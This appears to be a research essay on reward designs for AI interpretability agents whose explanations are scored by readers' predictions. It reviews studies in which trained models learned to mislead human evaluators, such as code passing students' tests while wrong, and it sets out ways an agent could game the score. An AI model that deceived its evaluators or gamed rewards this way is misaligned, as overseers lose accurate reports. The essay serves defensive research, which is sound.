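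Wen and colleagues trained a model with each of two reward models, one that imitated judgments of similar arguments and one that imitated chatbot users' general preferences. After training, people approved 6.0 percentage points more of the answers with the first reward model and 9.4 points more with the second, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing.

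Nobody in this experiment predicted what the model would do, so these results are also about approval. One comparison is still relevant to the argument for prediction, because it replaced human judgment with a measured answer. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the true correctness of its answers, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often when it was wrong, at least on this task.

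### Advice about base rates

The easiest way to earn a prediction reward is probably to tell readers how often each answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the edits in a counterfactual test leave the refund model's output unchanged. Readers who know nothing about the model say "unchanged" 55% of the time, at random. Their accuracy is:

$$0.70 \times 0.55 + 0.30 \times 0.45 = 0.52$$

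The agent writes, "This model rarely changes its answer." Readers then predict "unchanged" every time and are right on 70% of items, up from 52%. That 18-point improvement is a normalized gain of 0.18 / 0.48 = 37.5%, slightly more than self-explanations produced for any of the 18 language models in Mayne and colleagues' study.

The sentence is true and might be useful to someone who has never seen the model. But it doesn't help readers tell which edits matter, and the agent could attach it to every report. Balancing the items, as Hase and Bansal did, removes the gain, because readers then score 50% with or without the sentence.

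Karvonen and colleagues exposed this habit by using a balanced set of cases. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 why models had agreed with users who stated an opinion about someone's conduct. The opinion had changed the model's answer in half of the cases and made no difference in the rest. Opus attributed the agreement to the opinion every time, so it was right exactly half the time. If the opinion had mattered in 90% of the cases, the same explanation would have been right 90% of the time and would have seemed insightful.

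Pres and colleagues tested Llama's rules on 400 borderline requests, half meant to lean toward refusal and half toward compliance. Because they balanced the requests by how they looked rather than by how Llama responded, a rule that only showed Llama to be more permissive than expected could still have raised the score.

The experimenter can tell the control group the base rate instead of balancing the items. In the invented test, both groups would then start from 70%, and only a more specific explanation could improve on that. This approach keeps the mix of items realistic, which suits a final evaluation. Balancing leaves more room for improvement, so it gives a clearer training signal. With either approach, a gain on unchanged items that comes with a loss on changed ones is the warning sign.

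The agent can still use finer base rates, such as "edits to the price change the answer more often than edits to the greeting." That seems fine, because they show something about what the model responds to, and an auditor could use them. Base rates and explanations differ partly in degree.

### Leaked answers and vague rules

If the agent knows the test items, it can list the answers. Drawing the items after the agent submits its explanation prevents this, but the agent can still leak something the items have in common, as the baseline that only named the hidden classes did in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

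An interpretability agent could also list answers less obviously. It can run the target model, so it could test a few hundred requests and give readers a table of the results. If the test contains similar requests, readers will look up the nearest one and learn no more than they would from watching the model work. The experimenter should keep near-duplicates out of the test, limit the length of the explanation, and compare it with the same number of examples chosen at random. If the gain shrinks as the test items become less like the requests the agent tried, that suggests the explanation is mostly a lookup table.

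Vague rules earn no reward if readers have to use them to predict an output. They earn a reward only when the judge sees the output before deciding whether the rule fits, as in Pres and colleagues' training, where Llama's rules could be reduced to "be safe."

Explanations get even worse when the reward is further removed from the model's behavior. Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model whose judge never saw a response and assessed only whether a rule seemed specific and accurate. Its rules had a consistency of 0.42 with actual behavior on validation requests, versus 0.84 for the model whose judges compared its rules with real responses. The comparison favors the second model, which was trained on this score, but the gap is large.

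### Test items the agent can anticipate

Wen and colleagues' other experiment is more troubling for a prediction reward, because the training didn't use human approval. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to solve programming problems that came with about 34 test cases each. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs with about 2.4 simple tests on average.

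So the reward depended on what the program did, and the model didn't choose the tests, but it still learned to mislead people. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although hardly more programs were correct, and they accepted 47.9% of the incorrect ones, up from 29.6%. An incorrect program from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, even though the model had never seen them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the students' tests were better at catching the untrained model's mistake. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests.

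If the experimenter always tests the refund model on short, ordinary requests with one field edited, the agent can learn to earn a high prediction score by explaining only how the model handles those requests. People who later spot-check the explanation will probably also try short, ordinary requests and find that it works.

An agent can also influence the items without choosing them. When Gemini wrote requests from Llama's rules, for example, extreme rules led to extreme requests. An agent that decides which behaviors to report can similarly leave out the ones it doesn't understand. The experimenter should therefore choose the behaviors, draw new items each time, and occasionally include a kind of item that never appeared in training. If the gain drops sharply on those items, the agent has learned to score well only on the kinds it was trained on.

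### A more predictable target model

Training can make a model easier to predict even without an explanation. If the control was measured only before training, the test will count that improvement as a benefit of the explanations. When Pres and colleagues trained Llama to follow its own rules, Gemini's accuracy at predicting Llama's refusals without any rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Compared with the old control, a rule with no useful information would have appeared to raise accuracy by 5.5 points. They avoided this mistake by running a new control after training.

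After this training, Llama also refused 10% of non-toxic requests, up from at most 3%. Pres and colleagues warn that training a model to be explainable may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

An interpretability agent usually can't alter its target model, but a company could make this possible, for example by letting the same agent propose repairs or by retraining the target until the agent's explanations score well. A more predictable refund model might be good, but the experimenter shouldn't credit the explanation for the change. Freezing the target while the agent trains prevents the problem. If the target has to change, each version needs its own control, and someone should check whether that version still does its job.

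### Readers who share a mistake

Suppose the students in a test all assume that companies are generous with refunds. Telling them "The model is stricter than you would expect" will improve their predictions, but experienced auditors who already expect a strict model will overcorrect and do worse. What the sentence tells readers depends on what they already believe, so the agent can raise its reward by learning the students' shared mistakes instead of studying the refund model.

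Simulated readers make it easier for an explanation to earn the reward without informing anyone, because the same few models take the test millions of times. One warning sign is that explanations improve some readers' predictions much more than others', as with the reports that Karvonen and colleagues' models learned to write. Another is that the improvement keeps growing for the readers used in training but stays flat for other readers.

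### Right about common cases, wrong about rare ones

An average can hide a few bad failures. In a hypothetical test, 95% of the items are ordinary requests and 5% are unusual. Readers without an explanation are right 60% of the time on both kinds. The agent can state a rule confidently, or it can add a warning about exceptions that makes readers hesitate a little on ordinary requests.

| | Ordinary requests | Unusual requests | Average, 5% unusual | Average, 20% unusual |
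|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Confident rule | 75% | 20% | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| Rule with a warning | 72% | 60% | 71.4% | 69.6% |

The confident rule earns slightly more reward when unusual requests are rare, although it makes readers much worse at predicting how the model handles those requests. If the experimenter raises the share of unusual requests to 20%, the rule with the warning earns clearly more.

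Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show how serious the hidden failure can be. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students all ruled out race and gender, and they most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite and wrote three sets of rules to explain it. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

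| What the student saw | Shows race and gender | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed dates | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and missed dates only | No | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages in the last column measure trust, a form of approval, and are rough because each group had only about ten students. Only the agreement column matters for a prediction reward, and it makes this the most worrying of the persuasion studies. A reader who applied the rules perfectly would correctly predict 98.2% of the model's outputs from the explanation that hides race and 98.9% from one that reveals it. Detecting that difference on ordinary defendants would take about 4,600 answers for each explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an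 explanation can agree with a model on every case and still omit the feature the model uses, if another feature always accompanies it.

An experimenter could expose the difference with far fewer answers by changing only the defendant's race. The explanation that hides race implies that this change never affects the model's output, but the model's own rules show that it sometimes does. Asking how the model treats different groups also seems to help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore explanations that address this question, and only one would have deployed the model.

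Karvonen and colleagues found a harmless version of the same failure. A small reasoning model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. A reader who believed this would predict its choice perfectly as long as the list stayed the same. But the choice depended mostly on the show's position. When the researchers moved it from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

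### Why the score gets less reliable during training

Even a score that works well at first may stop working as the agent trains on it. This is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first, then leveled off and fell.

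For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score roughly followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation's quality. The curve peaks at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and returns to zero at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$, so the best stopping point is at about 37% of the distance at which the benefit is gone. With larger imitations trained on more data, training could continue for longer before the true score began to fall. In a test with simulated readers, the simulated readers' gain serves as the imitation of the true score, which is people's gain. Nobody has measured whether the same curve applies to such a test.

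The mechanism is easy to see in a group of competing explanations. A candidate may win because it is better or because the simulated readers happen to overrate it. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the readers' errors vary with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and both follow independent bell curves, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is:

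$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose true quality and the errors both have a standard deviation of 5 points at the start, so half of the lead is real. As the agent improves, its explanations become more similar in quality, and the standard deviation of true quality falls to 2 points. If the standard deviation of the errors is still 5, only 4 / 29, or about 14%, of the lead is real. Training now mostly reinforces whatever the readers overrate.

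This is why human checks have to continue throughout training. What people are asked to do in those checks also matters. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, real people's approval rose along with the reward, so a check based on approval would have made the training look successful. Comparing people's predictions with the target model's behavior avoids this weakness.

### Which safeguards would help

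A placebo explanation, like Colin and colleagues' placebo heat maps, would make a useful second control. For the refund model, the experimenter could use a report that the agent wrote about a different company's model, with the names changed. The placebo should be as long as the real explanation. Comparing a whole group of candidates with the same placebo wouldn't change their ranking, so the experimenter would need placebos of several lengths to stop long explanations from winning on length. Because that requires more testing, placebos seem better suited to periodic checks than to every update.

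Penalties for misleading readers are attractive but awkward. Let $g$ be the share of items on which an explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and $l$ the share on which it does the reverse. The reward could be:

$$g - \lambda\,l$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the ordinary gain. With $\lambda = 3$, an explanation that fixes 15 answers in 100 and spoils 5 earns a reward of zero. But single answers are noisy. If two readers are each right 60% of the time by luck, a worthless explanation will seem to fix 24% of the answers and spoil 24%, for a reward of −48 points with $\lambda = 3$. The experimenter should instead compare average accuracy on whole categories of request, such as those that mention a lawyer, and penalize losses in any category. A heavy penalty also encourages the agent to say nothing, since an empty explanation spoils no answers. Some of this caution is welcome,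 because the agent should say less about cases it hasn't investigated.

A panel of varied readers protects against reports that exploit habits only some readers have. If the reward were the lowest gain on the panel instead of the average, any report that helps weak readers but misleads strong ones would get a negative score. But a panel may be less varied than it looks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, simulated readers from three developers made the same prediction about 85% of the time. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) similarly found that panels of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models on the panel made some of the same errors. People with different backgrounds would add more variety than another language model.

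The most promising addition is probably a second AI system that reads the explanation and looks for requests where it would mislead readers. This opponent could search for the stiffly worded request that doesn't mention a lawyer, or the defendant whose race alone changes the model's answer. It would target rare failures, which random test items mostly miss. Pres and colleagues did not test their rules on deliberately adversarial requests, and they expect their method to miss rare behaviors. The cost looks manageable, since one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, with 5 to 15 experiments on the target model, costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one.

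The opponent needs limits, though. Language models have many unstable behaviors, such as changing a character's name from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, and no explanation could cover them all. Karvonen and colleagues filtered such cases out of their test, and an opponent's items would need the same filter. Testing each explanation only on the items designed to defeat it would also be unfair, so the experimenter can pool the items found against all the candidate explanations and give the same pool to every reader, including the control group. Ordinary requests should still make up a good part of the test, or the agent will learn to write long lists of exceptions.

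A related idea is to train a checker alongside the agent, which *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested on grade-school math problems. A small model learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the checker accepted in one role, and wrong solutions that fooled it in another. Over several rounds the checker became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions. However, they became worse at judging the deceptive ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

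The prediction test could supply labels for training a checker to recognize explanations that lower readers' accuracy. The checker might help filter out bad explanations before any reader sees them. It shouldn't replace the test, because a checker that sees only the text may learn what misleading explanations usually sound like, and the agent can then change its style. Researchers also shouldn't judge such detectors by how well they catch misleading text that someone planted. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's activations. It had previously detected deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs that ordinary training had produced.

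The agent can learn to satisfy any of these safeguards, so some human tests have to stay outside training altogether. This is hard because a test also shapes the agent when researchers use it to choose settings or decide which version to keep. Pres and colleagues chose their training settings partly by performance on a small subset of the test in which Gemini writes requests from Llama's rules. The test was therefore not fully independent, though this doesn't invalidate the large improvement they report on it.

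An experimenter could divide the human tests into two sets. One would guide decisions during training, such as when to stop or which simulated readers to replace. The other would have its own readers, behaviors and edits, and nobody would look at its results until the agent was finished. If people gained 15 points on the first set and 3 on the second, the experimenter should treat the 3-point gain as the better estimate of how much the explanations help.
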